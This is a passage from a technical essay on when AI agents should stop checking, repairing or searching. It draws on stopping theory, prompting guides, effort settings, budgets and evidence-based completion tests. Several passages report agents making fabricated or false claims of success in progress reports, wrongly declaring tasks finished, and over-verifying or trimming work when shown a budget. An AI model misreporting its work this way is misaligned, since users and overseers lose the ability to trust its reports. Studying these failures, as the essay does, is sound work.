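The rule considers only the next check, so it could reject a check whose benefit comes later. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, worked out when this matters. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment with a usable answer, which improves the longer it runs. Ideally, it stops as soon as the expected value of more computation is no longer positive. Calculating that value exactly requires considering every later decision to continue or stop, so programs often estimate only the gain from one more step.

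Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this short-sighted estimate gives the best stopping time under two conditions. The estimate must take negligible time to make, and once another step isn't worth taking, no later step can be. The second condition holds if the gain from each step doesn't grow as the answer improves and the penalty for each extra unit of time doesn't shrink. Independent repeats of one check satisfy it, because each clean result lowers *q* and a longer context makes each call more expensive.

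The condition fails when a step is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a browser test costs $2 to build and $0.40 to run, and has an 80% chance of catching a $20 fault that is present 30% of the time. Building the test finds nothing by itself, so an agent following the one-step rule would not build it. But building and running it together cost $2.40 and save an expected $4.80. An agent should treat steps that are worthwhile only together as a single step.

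Gains can also start late. Hansen and Zilberstein cite an algorithm for probabilistic inference that is expected to improve little at first but substantially after several steps, so a rule that looks only one step ahead stops it too soon. The game-building model in *GameAnything* similarly made almost all of its gains after the first round of revision.

Their remedy is to work out the whole policy in advance. It starts from records of how the quality of an answer usually changes with time. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the last possible step and finds the better choice at each combination of quality and time:

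$$V(x,t) = \max\left\{\,U(x,t),\ \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid x)\,V(y,t+1)\right\}$$

Here *x* is the quality now, *y* is a possible quality after one more step, *U* is the value of stopping and *V* is the value of making the best choice from then on. The result is a table that a program can consult during the run with almost no computation. A developer with logs of many similar jobs could in principle build one for an agent, but the agent would still have to know the quality of its current work. Hansen and Zilberstein acknowledge that a program often can't know this for certain.

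### Searching for a cause

Diagnosis needs a rule of its own, because an agent that is looking for the cause of a fault has no finished work to check. It should continue while

$$p\,V > k$$

where *p* is the chance that the next step leads to a fix, *V* is the value of the fix and *k* is the cost of the step. Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule. Suppose an agent has spent $15 looking for a fix worth $12, and the next step costs $1 and has a 25% chance of success. The step is worth $3, so the agent should take it, even though the job has already lost money. The $15 is gone whether the agent continues or stops.

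Past failures still count as evidence. An agent that keeps assuming a 25% chance of success would never stop, even though twelve failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time if that assumption were right. A simple correction is to start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next step succeeds is then 1/(*n* + 2). If each step costs $1 and a fix is worth $12, the agent would give up after ten failures, even without a spending cap.

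A check that finds nothing can make the next one more likely to succeed, because it narrows the search. Suppose a fault has four equally likely causes, each test costs $4, and fixing the fault is worth $12. The first test has a one in four chance of finding the cause, so it is worth only $3, and an agent following the one-step rule would stop. But the agent would find the cause after 2.5 tests on average, at a cost of $10, so the whole search is worthwhile. The agent therefore has to look beyond the next test when it has a complete list of possible causes. If it is only guessing, repeated failure is a reason to stop.

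Choosing which suspect to test first is a problem in the economics of search. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She may keep only the best reward she finds. Each box has a reservation price, the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening that box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

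If each box either holds the same prize *R*, with probability *p*, or is empty, and the fee is *c*, the reservation price is

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

Pandora should then start with the box that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose one suspected cause has a 50% chance of being right and costs $2 to test, and another has a 30% chance and costs $0.30. Testing the less likely one first costs $1.70 on average, compared with $2.15 for testing the more likely one first. A search stops being worthwhile when *z* falls below zero, which happens when *pR* is less than *c*, as in the rule for diagnosis.

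When options have different payoffs, it may be better to try a long shot first. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper production process. One costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 0.2 probability of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The company does slightly better by starting with the second, with an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9, even though the first is better by most ordinary measures. This is because the company doesn't have to pay for the first process if the second succeeds. An agent may have a similar reason to try a quick fix before it investigates, even if the fix is unlikely to work, provided it can undo the change.

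Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The boxes must be independent, Pandora must know the fees in advance, and she can't abandon a box halfway through opening it. Debugging usually violates all three assumptions. An agent rarely knows how much work a line of investigation will take, and ruling out one cause often changes how likely the others are. Ordering checks by chance per dollar is still a reasonable starting point, and Weitzman suggests using his model as a rough guide.

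### The scrollbar at $100 an hour

At list prices, the scrollbar session that Willison described would have cost $12.11. Assuming a developer costs $100 an hour, that would pay for about seven minutes of work. It would pay for about fourteen and a half minutes at $50 an hour, or three and a half at $200.

So whether the agent was worth its cost depends on what would have happened without it. Some readers thought a web developer could have hidden the scrollbar in a minute, which would cost $1.67, about a seventh of what the agent cost. Pydantic's developer needed about an hour to find the cause of a different scrollbar, even with an agent's help, and at that rate an hour costs about eight times as much as Willison's session. If nobody would otherwise have fixed the scrollbar, the $12.11 should be compared with the value of removing it, which may have been very little for a glitch in a project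 still under development.

The developer still has to write the prompt and read the result. If that takes two minutes, the total cost of the session rises to $15.44 and the break-even to just over nine minutes. But the session used part of Willison's plan allowance, so instead of paying for it separately, he gave up whatever else he could have done with that part.

These totals describe the whole run in hindsight, but the rule for diagnosis applies to one step at a time. The cost of each step isn't available, so the rule can only be tested roughly. The 17 steps on Willison's list cost an average of $0.71. If the fix was worth $12, an average step was worth taking if it had at least about a 6% chance of leading to the fix. Steps like starting the site and building the measuring server were useful only as part of a longer plan, so the agent would have had to judge them together.

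### Giving agents the numbers

Several recent methods try to apply this theory to language models. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer a model generates as one of Weitzman's boxes. The boxes are identical, so the only question is when to stop opening them. The program stops at the first answer whose score reaches the reservation price. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and another answer is worth generating only if it would raise the best score by at least 0.2 points on average. The reservation price is then 8, and the program needs five answers on average. The spread of scores isn't known beforehand, so the method has to learn it while generating answers.

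*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses a method closer to Wald's test. A program asks a model the same question repeatedly and stops when its confidence in a hypothesis about the answers passes a chosen level. This can reduce the number of repeated questions, but consistent answers can still be wrong if the model makes the same mistake every time.

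*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning before each action. A small trained component decides at regular checkpoints whether the model has reasoned enough. It learns from whether the action chosen after partial reasoning matches the one chosen after full reasoning. Each extra checkpoint multiplies the reward by a discount, *γ*. If *γ* is 0.95, one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match by at least 5.3% in relative terms, for example from 80% to 84.2%. However, a matching action can still be wrong, and the discount doesn't account for how serious a particular mistake would be.

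*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tests whether a model can weigh uncertainty against the penalty for checking on its own. In the simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize, and the model knows each box's chance of holding it. The model can choose a box immediately or look inside one first, which discounts its eventual reward by a factor of *γ*. Even small models could reason about this trade-off, but models struggled to account for penalties in two more realistic tasks.

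The paper's rule for the box task is to commit when the best box's chance exceeds *γ* and otherwise to look. This rule is right for two boxes, but with more boxes, following it can lead to too much checking. If the chances are 50%, 25% and 25% and *γ* is 0.6, committing at once has an expected reward of 0.50, while looking in the best box first has an expected reward of 0.48.

Repairs need a different calculation because they can spoil good work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, compare handing in the current version with making exactly one more repair. If *b* is the chance that the work is already valid, *α* the chance that a repair fixes invalid work and *β* the chance that it damages valid work, the expected gain is

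$$G = (1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

The gain is positive only while *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). For GPT-5.6, Cuadron and Gupta's figures suggest an *α* of about 0.3 and a *β* of about 0.02, at least when the agent keeps its conversation history. With these values, the agent should stop repairing once it is about 94% sure the work is correct, even if repairs take no time or compute.

The method estimates *b* by having a verifier vote on the work several times and correcting for how often the verifier accepts bad work or rejects good work. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, the method finished with valid answers 60.6 percentage points more often than a fixed five rounds of repair, and averaged 0.72 rounds. The size of that gain depends on how damaging the repairs are, and in some of Wu and colleagues' runs *β* was close to 0.94. The method also treats repeated votes as independent,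 which Wu and colleagues acknowledge they may not be.

### Can agents estimate *q* and *L*?

The main objection to this is that an agent doesn't know the numbers. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how badly agents judge their own success. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, which ran on the same model but couldn't run the tests, read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was right.

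| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Given one of each, a reviewer would assign the good patch the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's stated confidence likewise exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks.

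This overconfidence should lead to too little checking. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate implies that *q* is 23%, but it was actually 78%. If a fault costs $2 and a check still costs $0.40, an agent that relied on the estimate would skip a check with an expected saving of $1.25. Low confidence in finished work therefore can't be the usual reason for over-verification, at least on tasks this hard.

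Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success partway through a run. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The estimates fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. An agent that checked its work because of such doubts would therefore check good and bad work about equally often, though the experiment didn't test whether agents act on such doubts.

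*L*, the harm a defect would do, is even harder to estimate. Estimates of the chance of a defect can be compared with results, but the harm depends on what the work is for. The same scrollbar could do more harm on a page where customers pay than on a private demo. An agent can sometimes guess the work's purpose from the code, but the user usually knows it.

One reply is that the rule tolerates large errors. In the table, a fivefold error in *L* changes the right number of checks by about one. If the agent mistakes the $5,000 fault for a $25,000 one, it makes a seventh check and wastes $0.40. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent considering a repair needs to know only whether the gain is positive, not its exact size. When their verifier is too poor to determine even that, a fallback keeps the current version unless a new one is better by a clear margin. Errors about independence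 are more serious, because an agent that treats five identical checks as different will pay for four that can't find anything new.

Developers can also use records of past results instead of the agent's opinion. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that adjusting the estimates to fit past results removed nearly all of the average error. This gives a good figure for *q* across a type of task, but it doesn't help to tell a good run from a bad one. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. This request also appeared to help Gemini and Claude tell good patches from bad ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

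Such estimates cost $0.23 per task with the ordinary review and $0.52 with the search for bugs, so neither is a sensible way to decide whether to make a $0.40 check. Both fail the first of Hansen and Zilberstein's conditions. Asking the working agent to report its own uncertainty may also distract it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the agents had to report more about their uncertainty.

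An agent may estimate the value of another check well and still not act on the estimate. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When the tool was failing, the models whose judgements were recorded rated its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of seven models answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, but it answered only one when it was free to keep searching.

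Zhang and colleagues also asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates implied that it should. Telling the models the price of each search didn't improve the small ones' decisions about when to stop. A harness rule that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results it had judged useless worked for every model. The researchers chose five by trying the rule on 100 practice questions, so the rule didn't require anyone to estimate *q* or *L* during a run.

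In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to avoid such estimates. He doubted that people calculate the value of every option, and suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. In his example, a person selling a house decides that any price over $15,000 is satisfactory, and so doesn't have to estimate the cost of getting more information. The tolerance in a visual regression test works the same way, since an agent can stop at the first page that passes.

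Simon gives two reasons a seller might accept $16,000 even though they would rather have $25,000. Offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller can't compare them all, and beyond a certain point more money may add little satisfaction. Similarly, fixing a page's remaining faults may add little if nobody would notice them. But somebody still has to set the standard, and they can set it too low. A seller who would take $15,000 in a market that pays $25,000 will sell too soon, and an agent that checks only whether a page loads will hand it over even if its buttons don't work.

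## Instructions, effort settings and budgets

A developer can influence when an agent stops without asking it to estimate *q* or *L*. The simplest way is to write a rule into the prompt. The developer can also change the effort setting, or set an externally enforced budget that ends the run.

### Two guides that disagree

In its guide to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to delete prompt lines such as "double-check your answer" and "use a subagent to verify". (A subagent is a helper agent that the main agent starts and gives part of the job.) It also advises them to remove any separate checking step that an older harness adds. According to Anthropic, these deletions save tokens with no loss in quality.

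Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends nearly the opposite for long runs. It advises developers to have the agent set up a way of checking its work and use it at regular intervals, with subagents comparing the work against the specification. Anthropic's reason is that separate checkers with a fresh context tend to do better than an agent criticising its own work.

Neither guide gives figures, and both could be right, possibly because the models differ. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all current Claude models, generally advises asking the model to check its work against stated criteria before it finishes. Opus 5 is the exception because it already does this. But Fable 5 doesn't seem to neglect checking either, since Anthropic credits it with "excellent verification behavior" at higher effort.

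The length of the job probably explains more. The Fable 5 advice is for runs that may last hours or days, in which an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it. Anthropic's suggested instruction leaves the interval between checks blank, but a rough calculation can fill it in. Suppose a check costs *c* and always finds a mistake, mistakes occur at a rate of *r* per dollar of work, and the agent has to redo whatever it did after the mistake. If it checks after every *w* dollars of work, each mistake wastes half an interval on average. Checks and rework together then add this much to each dollar of work:

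$$\frac{c}{w} + \frac{r\,w}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when } w = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

If a check costs $0.40 and the agent makes one mistake per $20 of work, it should check after every $4 of work. Checks and rework then add about 20 cents to each dollar of work, compared with about 43 cents if it checked after every dollar. A $40 job would need ten checks. A $3 job would end before the first check was due, and Opus 5 would check it at the end without being told.

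A fresh subagent may also be a better checker because it isn't working from an earlier interpretation of the task, as GPT-5.6 was with its decorators. This can't fully explain the conflict, since Anthropic also advises against using subagents to double-check Opus 5's work. Cuadron and Gupta's model reviewers did little better than guessing, which is another reason for caution. A subagent that runs the program might do better than one that only reads it.

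### What deleting an instruction saves

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic test on a customer-support benchmark with six faulty prompts, each made by adding one fault to a clean prompt. The faults included "verify twice", "be maximally thorough" and a pair of contradictory refund rules. Moving the prompts from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 cut the average cost by about 18%, mainly because of lower prices. An automatic audit that removed the faults cut it by a further 9% and raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

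The 9% is an average over all six prompts, so it doesn't show how much "verify twice" cost. Martin does report that the phrase made Opus 5 look up the order twice for every refund. The accuracy gain came from removing the contradictory rules, a scratchpad that interfered with tool calls, and a retired setting that made the platform reject requests, so the test gives no sign that removing the extra check improved the answers.

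How much a developer saves by deleting a verification instruction probably depends on its wording. Weinberger and Hozez's certainty instruction more than doubled Sonnet 5's cost per success, so deleting an instruction like "re-verify repeatedly until you are certain" may save more than half. The plain instruction tested in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* barely changed the cost, so deleting "run the tests before you finish" may save almost nothing.

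### Matching tests to the risk

GPT-6 Astra tends to test coding work thoroughly before it treats a task as complete, and on small tasks it can run broader tests than necessary. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests adding an instruction to run tests that suit the change, complete any required checks, and then "broaden or repeat testing only when new changes, failures, or unresolved concerns justify it". The same prompt rules out writing tests for low-impact, reversible changes if those tests would only mirror the code.

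This instruction nearly forbids redundant verification, because an agent needs a reason to repeat a check. It is better than a fixed number of tests, since it allows another test after a late edit, a step that some agents in *Lolbench* skipped. Its weak point is the phrase "unresolved concerns", because a cautious agent can nearly always find one. Like the bounded-work template that Weinberger and Hozez tested, it also doesn't help an agent that has misread the request and therefore sees nothing wrong.

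By contrast, another prompt in OpenAI's guide is meant to stop Astra from pausing too early. It includes an instruction not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". A developer who copies both prompts gives the agent a reason to stop and a reason to continue, much as Weinberger and Hozez's certainty prompt did.

The advice changed again with the next version. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends asking the model to verify that it has completed the work, and suggests higher effort to help it persist through the final checks on complex or long tasks. OpenAI now has to correct for stopping too early, because GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Each guide seems to correct the habits of one model, and a prompt tuned for that model may be wrong for its successor.

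Anthropic likewise advises developers to assume that a technique that names a model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another. Its overview lists verification on coding tasks as one way Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 differ from their predecessors, but doesn't specify whether they verify more or less. For Opus 5.5, it lists effort calibration but not verification.

A limit on tests can apply to the checks an agent runs or to the test files it leaves in the project. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* limits only the files. The agent can check its work however it likes, using throwaway scripts, but should add permanent tests only where the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change, at roughly one per stated behaviour. Anthropic reports that this instruction substantially reduces permanent test code and unrequested additions,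 with no measurable change in task success. The result is easier for a person to review, but the agent could still spend an hour on throwaway checks.

For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the agent to act once it has enough information and not to work out again any fact the conversation has already established. It also suggests having the agent check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the session. In Anthropic's testing, this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The check should take little compute because the evidence is already in the context. It targets the false claims of success that made up about half of Meiklejohn's log, but it wouldn't have found his dead cards unless the agent had noticed that no tool result showed a click.

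### Scope and purpose

An instruction about scope specifies what the agent should deliver. Anthropic suggests that when a user asks Fable 5 a question or describes a problem, it should report its findings and not apply a fix until the user asks for one. Willison asked why a scrollbar was there, so under this rule the agent would have stopped after the diagnosis. That would have saved only two of the 17 steps he listed, the trial fix and its confirmation.

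Telling the agent what the answer was worth might have shortened the search itself. Anthropic advises users to give the reason for a request, because Fable 5 tends to perform better when the prompt explains the intent. Willison could have added that the page was still under development and that hiding the scrollbar would be enough, which would have given the agent some indication of *L*. Anthropic presents this advice as a way to get better results and gives no figures for its effect on cost.

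### What effort changes

Current Claude models generally have five effort levels: low, medium, high, extra high and max. Anthropic says the setting controls how many tokens Claude uses on a request. Hallie (2026) writes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that at higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests, double-checks more, and gets further through a job before returning to the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask for missing information than to use tokens looking for it.

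The harness sends the effort level with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. According to Hallie, the level determines how thorough and certain the model must be before it considers the task done. This resembles the threshold in a sequential test. In the earlier example, an agent that stopped once the chance of a defect fell below 10% would make one check, and an agent that stopped below 0.1% would make four. The comparison is loose because the model may not calculate any such chance, and a user who selects "high" can't tell what threshold that implies.

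Higher effort doesn't commit the agent to every check it planned. In Hallie's example, Claude plans to test three explanations for a bug. If the first test finds the cause, Claude will typically say the other two are unnecessary and skip them.

Raising the effort can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Hallie recommends higher effort if Claude got something wrong because it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. If Claude had the relevant context, clearly tried and still failed, she recommends a larger model. But she notes that on routine work a larger model uses more tokens on extra verification, at a higher price per token.

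Instructions don't always work as a substitute for the effort setting. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still did some thinking when told to answer directly without deliberating, so Anthropic recommends lowering the effort instead. On Opus 5, however, lower effort can reduce thinking without reliably shortening the reply, so a developer who wants shorter replies has to ask for them.

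The same effort level can mean a different amount of thinking on different models, so Anthropic advises developers who have already tested every level on Fable 5 to test them again on Fable 5.1.

Changing the effort level during a run can also cost more than it saves. Martin explains that on most Claude models, the change makes the cached text unusable, so the harness has to cache the whole context again. At Anthropic's standard prices, writing text to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from there. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 avoid this problem. For other models, Martin suggests waiting to change the level until the harness compacts the history, when it has to rebuild much of the cache anyway.

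### What higher effort buys

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) recommends extra high effort for most coding work. It describes max, the highest level, as more prone to overthinking, with diminishing returns and sometimes runaway token use on long runs. Anthropic's warning for Opus 5 is milder. It says max can help on the most demanding tasks but may also show diminishing returns.

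Anthropic's accounts of how effort affects simple tasks don't fully agree. Hallie writes that higher effort generally doesn't inflate the work on them. But the Fable 5 guide says that at higher effort the model can gather more context and deliberate more than a routine task needs. An informal newsletter test, Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, supports the second account. In five rounds of experiments, the model solved the same problems by the same method at every effort level, and spent the extra time at higher levels on re-verification and caveats. This is weak evidence about effort in general, because problems the model can solve at every level can't show where higher effort helps.

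Martin gives figures for two harder tests, FrontierCode Diamond (50 very difficult coding tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions, which the model answered without tools). The last column treats each score as the share of tasks that succeeded.

| Test and model | Effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 | Low | 11.5% | $5.35 | $46.52 |
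| FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 | Max | 30.9% | $19.00 | $61.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | Low | about 53% | $0.30 | $0.57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | Max | about 61% | $2.23 | $3.66 |

On the coding tasks, max effort costs $13.65 more per task than low effort and succeeds 19.4 percentage points more often, so each additional success costs about $70. That is cheap for a task that would take a programmer a day, but far too expensive for fixing a stray scrollbar.

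On Humanity's Last Exam, the final step up to max effort raises the score by about half a point and the cost by 46%. Each additional right answer costs about $140, compared with about $16 over the lower steps. Half a point is also within the test's run-to-run noise, so the extra spending may not have improved accuracy. The model had no tools on this test, so it couldn't have run any checks outside its own reasoning.

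Independent results are mixed. On Weinberger and Hozez's software issues, Opus 5 cost more than four times as much at extra-high effort as at low effort and did no better. In Rodionov's games, moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort improved the notes-only agent's score considerably and raised its cost by only 8%. The extra thinking may have partly offset its own cost by helping the agent avoid wasted moves.

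An agent is more likely to stop too early if its effort is set too low. Martin describes an agent that answers from the first search result when it needed the third, and skips a check it would normally run. Its answer looks finished but rests on partial information. Fable 5.1 is also more likely to answer from memory at low effort, without searching. Users can see when high effort raises their bill, but they may not notice a skipped check until much later.

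Martin advises running a sample of one's own tasks at every effort level. If the scores barely change, and the tasks aren't so easy that the agent always succeeds, more effort won't help. An automatic search of this kind on a customer-support benchmark replaced Opus 4.8 at high effort with Sonnet 5 at low effort and a corrected prompt. On tickets that the search hadn't seen, the score rose from 78.6% to 90.5%, at about a fifth of the cost. There were only 14 such tickets. The model, effort and prompt also all changed at once, so the result doesn't show the effect of lower effort alone.

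### What a budget limits

Hallie points out that an effort setting influences how much work an agent does but doesn't cap it. An agent at low effort can still run for hours on a job it can't finish. A budget prevents that, but each kind of budget leaves something uncontrolled.

| Limit on | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | The length of one response, including thinking | The number of responses in a run |
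| Tokens per run | The total amount of text | The price, which varies with the kind of token |
| Money | The bill | How long the user waits |
| Steps | The number of times the loop repeats | The cost of each step, which grows with the context |
| Time | How long the user waits | Spending by helpers that work at the same time |
| Helper agents | How many work at once, or how many levels of helpers there are | The cost of each helper |

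On Fable 5.1, a million tokens of cached text cost $0.25 and a million tokens of new input cost $10. A limit of a million input tokens could therefore end a run at a cost of $0.25 or $10.

Helper agents can multiply quickly if they can start their own helpers. If every agent starts three, two levels give 12 helpers and three levels give 39. Claude Code has one setting that limits the number of levels and another that limits how many helpers work at once. The second doesn't limit the total, because new helpers can start as old ones finish. Anthropic also offers a limit in dollars, which is the most direct protection against a large bill.

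The type of limit affects what the user receives. A limit on tokens per response cuts the response off partway through, which can happen to long documents at Fable 5.1's highest effort levels, where the model may think for a long time before it starts writing. A limit on steps or money can end the run between any two actions. The project's files stay as the last edit left them, perhaps untested, and the user may get no final report, because an agent normally writes one only when it decides to stop.

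A developer can reduce this problem by reserving part of the budget. Near the limit, the harness could block further tool calls and prompt the agent for a final message listing what it has finished, what it hasn't tested and what remains. Zhang, Wan and colleagues' search experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer many of the questions but almost never did until it had to. For code, the reserve should also be large enough to test the last edit or undo it.

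### A cap for a $20 task

A developer can use past runs to check whether it is sensible to let an agent spend up to $20 on a task worth $20. Suppose that, of 100 recorded runs on similar tasks, 60 had finished correctly by the time they had cost $5, 80 by $10, 85 by $15 and 86 by $20. Suppose also that an unfinished task is worth nothing, and that runs finishing between two of these amounts cost the midpoint on average.

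| Cap per run | Tasks finished | Total cost | Value minus cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60 | $350.00 | $850.00 | $5.83 | – |
| $10 | 80 | $500.00 | $1,100.00 | $6.25 | $7.50 |
| $15 | 85 | $587.50 | $1,112.50 | $6.91 | $17.50 |
| $20 | 86 | $660.00 | $1,060.00 | $7.67 | $72.50 |

The best cap is $15. Raising it to $20 lets 15 unfinished runs continue, and 14 of them spend another $5 each without finishing. In total, the developer pays $72.50 for one more success worth $20. This calculation applies the previous section's rule for diagnosis to a block of spending. A run that reaches $15 has a one in 15 chance of finishing within the next $5, so continuing is worth about $1.33 and costs about $4.83.

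Minimizing the cost per successful task would lead to a different choice, a $5 cap, because that measure leaves out the value of a success. With that cap, the agent would leave unfinished 25 tasks that it could have completed for less than they were worth.

The right cap depends heavily on how much each task is worth. If each task were worth $10, the developer should set the cap at $10, because the next five successes cost $17.50 each. If each were worth $100, even the last success would be worth more than the $72.50 it cost.

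The choice between $10 and $15 is close, with a difference of $12.50 over 100 runs, and the evidence against $20 comes from only 15 runs. Continuing from $15 to $20 would break even if about 22% of the remaining runs finished. At that rate, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one finish in 15 runs. A sample of 100 records is therefore too small to treat $15 as exact.

Starting again may be cheaper than continuing. A fresh run with a $5 cap costs $3.50 on average and succeeds 60% of the time, which works out to $5.83 per success. Continuing a run from $5 to $10 costs $7.50 per success. But this comparison only holds if the unfinished runs stalled by chance. If they stalled because their tasks were harder, a second attempt would probably stall too.

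These figures should count only runs that actually completed the task. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly declares success after spending $3 would make a low cap look better than it is.

### Agents that can see their budget

A hard cap works even if the agent isn't told about it. A developer can also tell the agent how much of its budget is left, so that it can plan its work. Anthropic's task budgets give the model a token allowance for the whole run and a running countdown. Hallie describes them as guidance that the model is trained to follow, so that it tries to finish as it nears the limit.

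However, a countdown can make a model cut its work short. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise its work and hand it over, or trims the work. According to Anthropic, this happens most often when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample context left and should continue.

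Sonnet 5 and some older Claude models keep track of their remaining context, and Claude may try to wrap up as it approaches the limit. If the harness compacts the history automatically, the job can continue past the limit, so Claude doesn't need to wrap up early. Anthropic suggests explaining this in the prompt. Regardless of compaction, remaining context is a poor guide to when an agent should stop, because it depends on how much text the run has produced and not on the value of the task.

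These reassurances may cause the opposite error. One of Anthropic's suggested prompts ends with an instruction never to stop a task early, no matter how much context remains. That could encourage false continuation when the agent has finished a task but still has doubts about it. A developer who uses such a line should also define what counts as finished. In its guidance for GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly advises developers to set success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long or tool-heavy work.

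Some models made poor use of information about prices and penalties in experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues and in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, which is not encouraging. But both concern the cost of an action, which isn't quite the same as a shrinking budget, and larger models may do better.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that showing a model a total can change when it stops, but not that it then stops at a better time. It therefore seems safer for the harness to enforce the cap and tell the agent about it only near the end, while enough money remains to test the last edit and write a report.

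## Completion tests and selective checking

A completion test determines whether an agent may declare a task finished, without relying on the agent's own judgement. In the simplest version, the agent can't finish until its work passes the tests already visible to it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, replayed 900 recorded attempts by a small model to repair short Python functions. When the model alone decided when to stop, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the visible tests to pass reduced this to 2.4% and raised the average number of revision rounds from 1.03 to 1.55.

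### Evidence-carrying termination

Many tasks have no tests. For questions that an agent answers by looking things up, Liu's evidence-carrying termination method instead uses a record of where each part of the answer came from.

1. Before the run, the developer lists the required claims, which here is just the size of the rise. The list also specifies which shop and months the evidence must cover and which calculations the agent may use. The agent can't change it.
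2. During the run, the harness stores a receipt for every tool call, with the value returned, whether the call succeeded, and which shop and month it concerns.
3. When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits a certificate. For each claim, this gives the value (say $1,200), the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.
4. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks that no required claim is missing and that every receipt exists, succeeded and covers the right shop and month. It then redoes the calculation from the recorded values, a step called deterministic replay.
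5. If everything matches, the program returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with a reason, such as a receipt for the wrong month.

Liu removed the checks one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the search for missing claims, the program passed all 36 answers that lacked a part. Without the replay, it passed all 36 in which somebody had altered a figure after the agent retrieved it. Removing the check for invented receipts let no faulty answers through, because other checks caught the same answers.

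The earlier tests used fixed snapshots, but Liu also let agents keep working after a refusal, on 22 new tasks. Each run began with either all the evidence in place or some missing but still obtainable, and the agent could make up to four more decisions and three more tool calls. Liu ran each starting point three times. The comparison controller copies one from an existing agent system, whose critic accepts most signals that the agent is done.

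| What decides when to stop | Stopped too early | Continued when finished | Completed with support | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the whole record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 1.99 |

The language model was a cautious reviewer and sent back about a third of the finished work. It used more turns and completed fewer tasks than Liu's method, making it the worst choice here on both measures.

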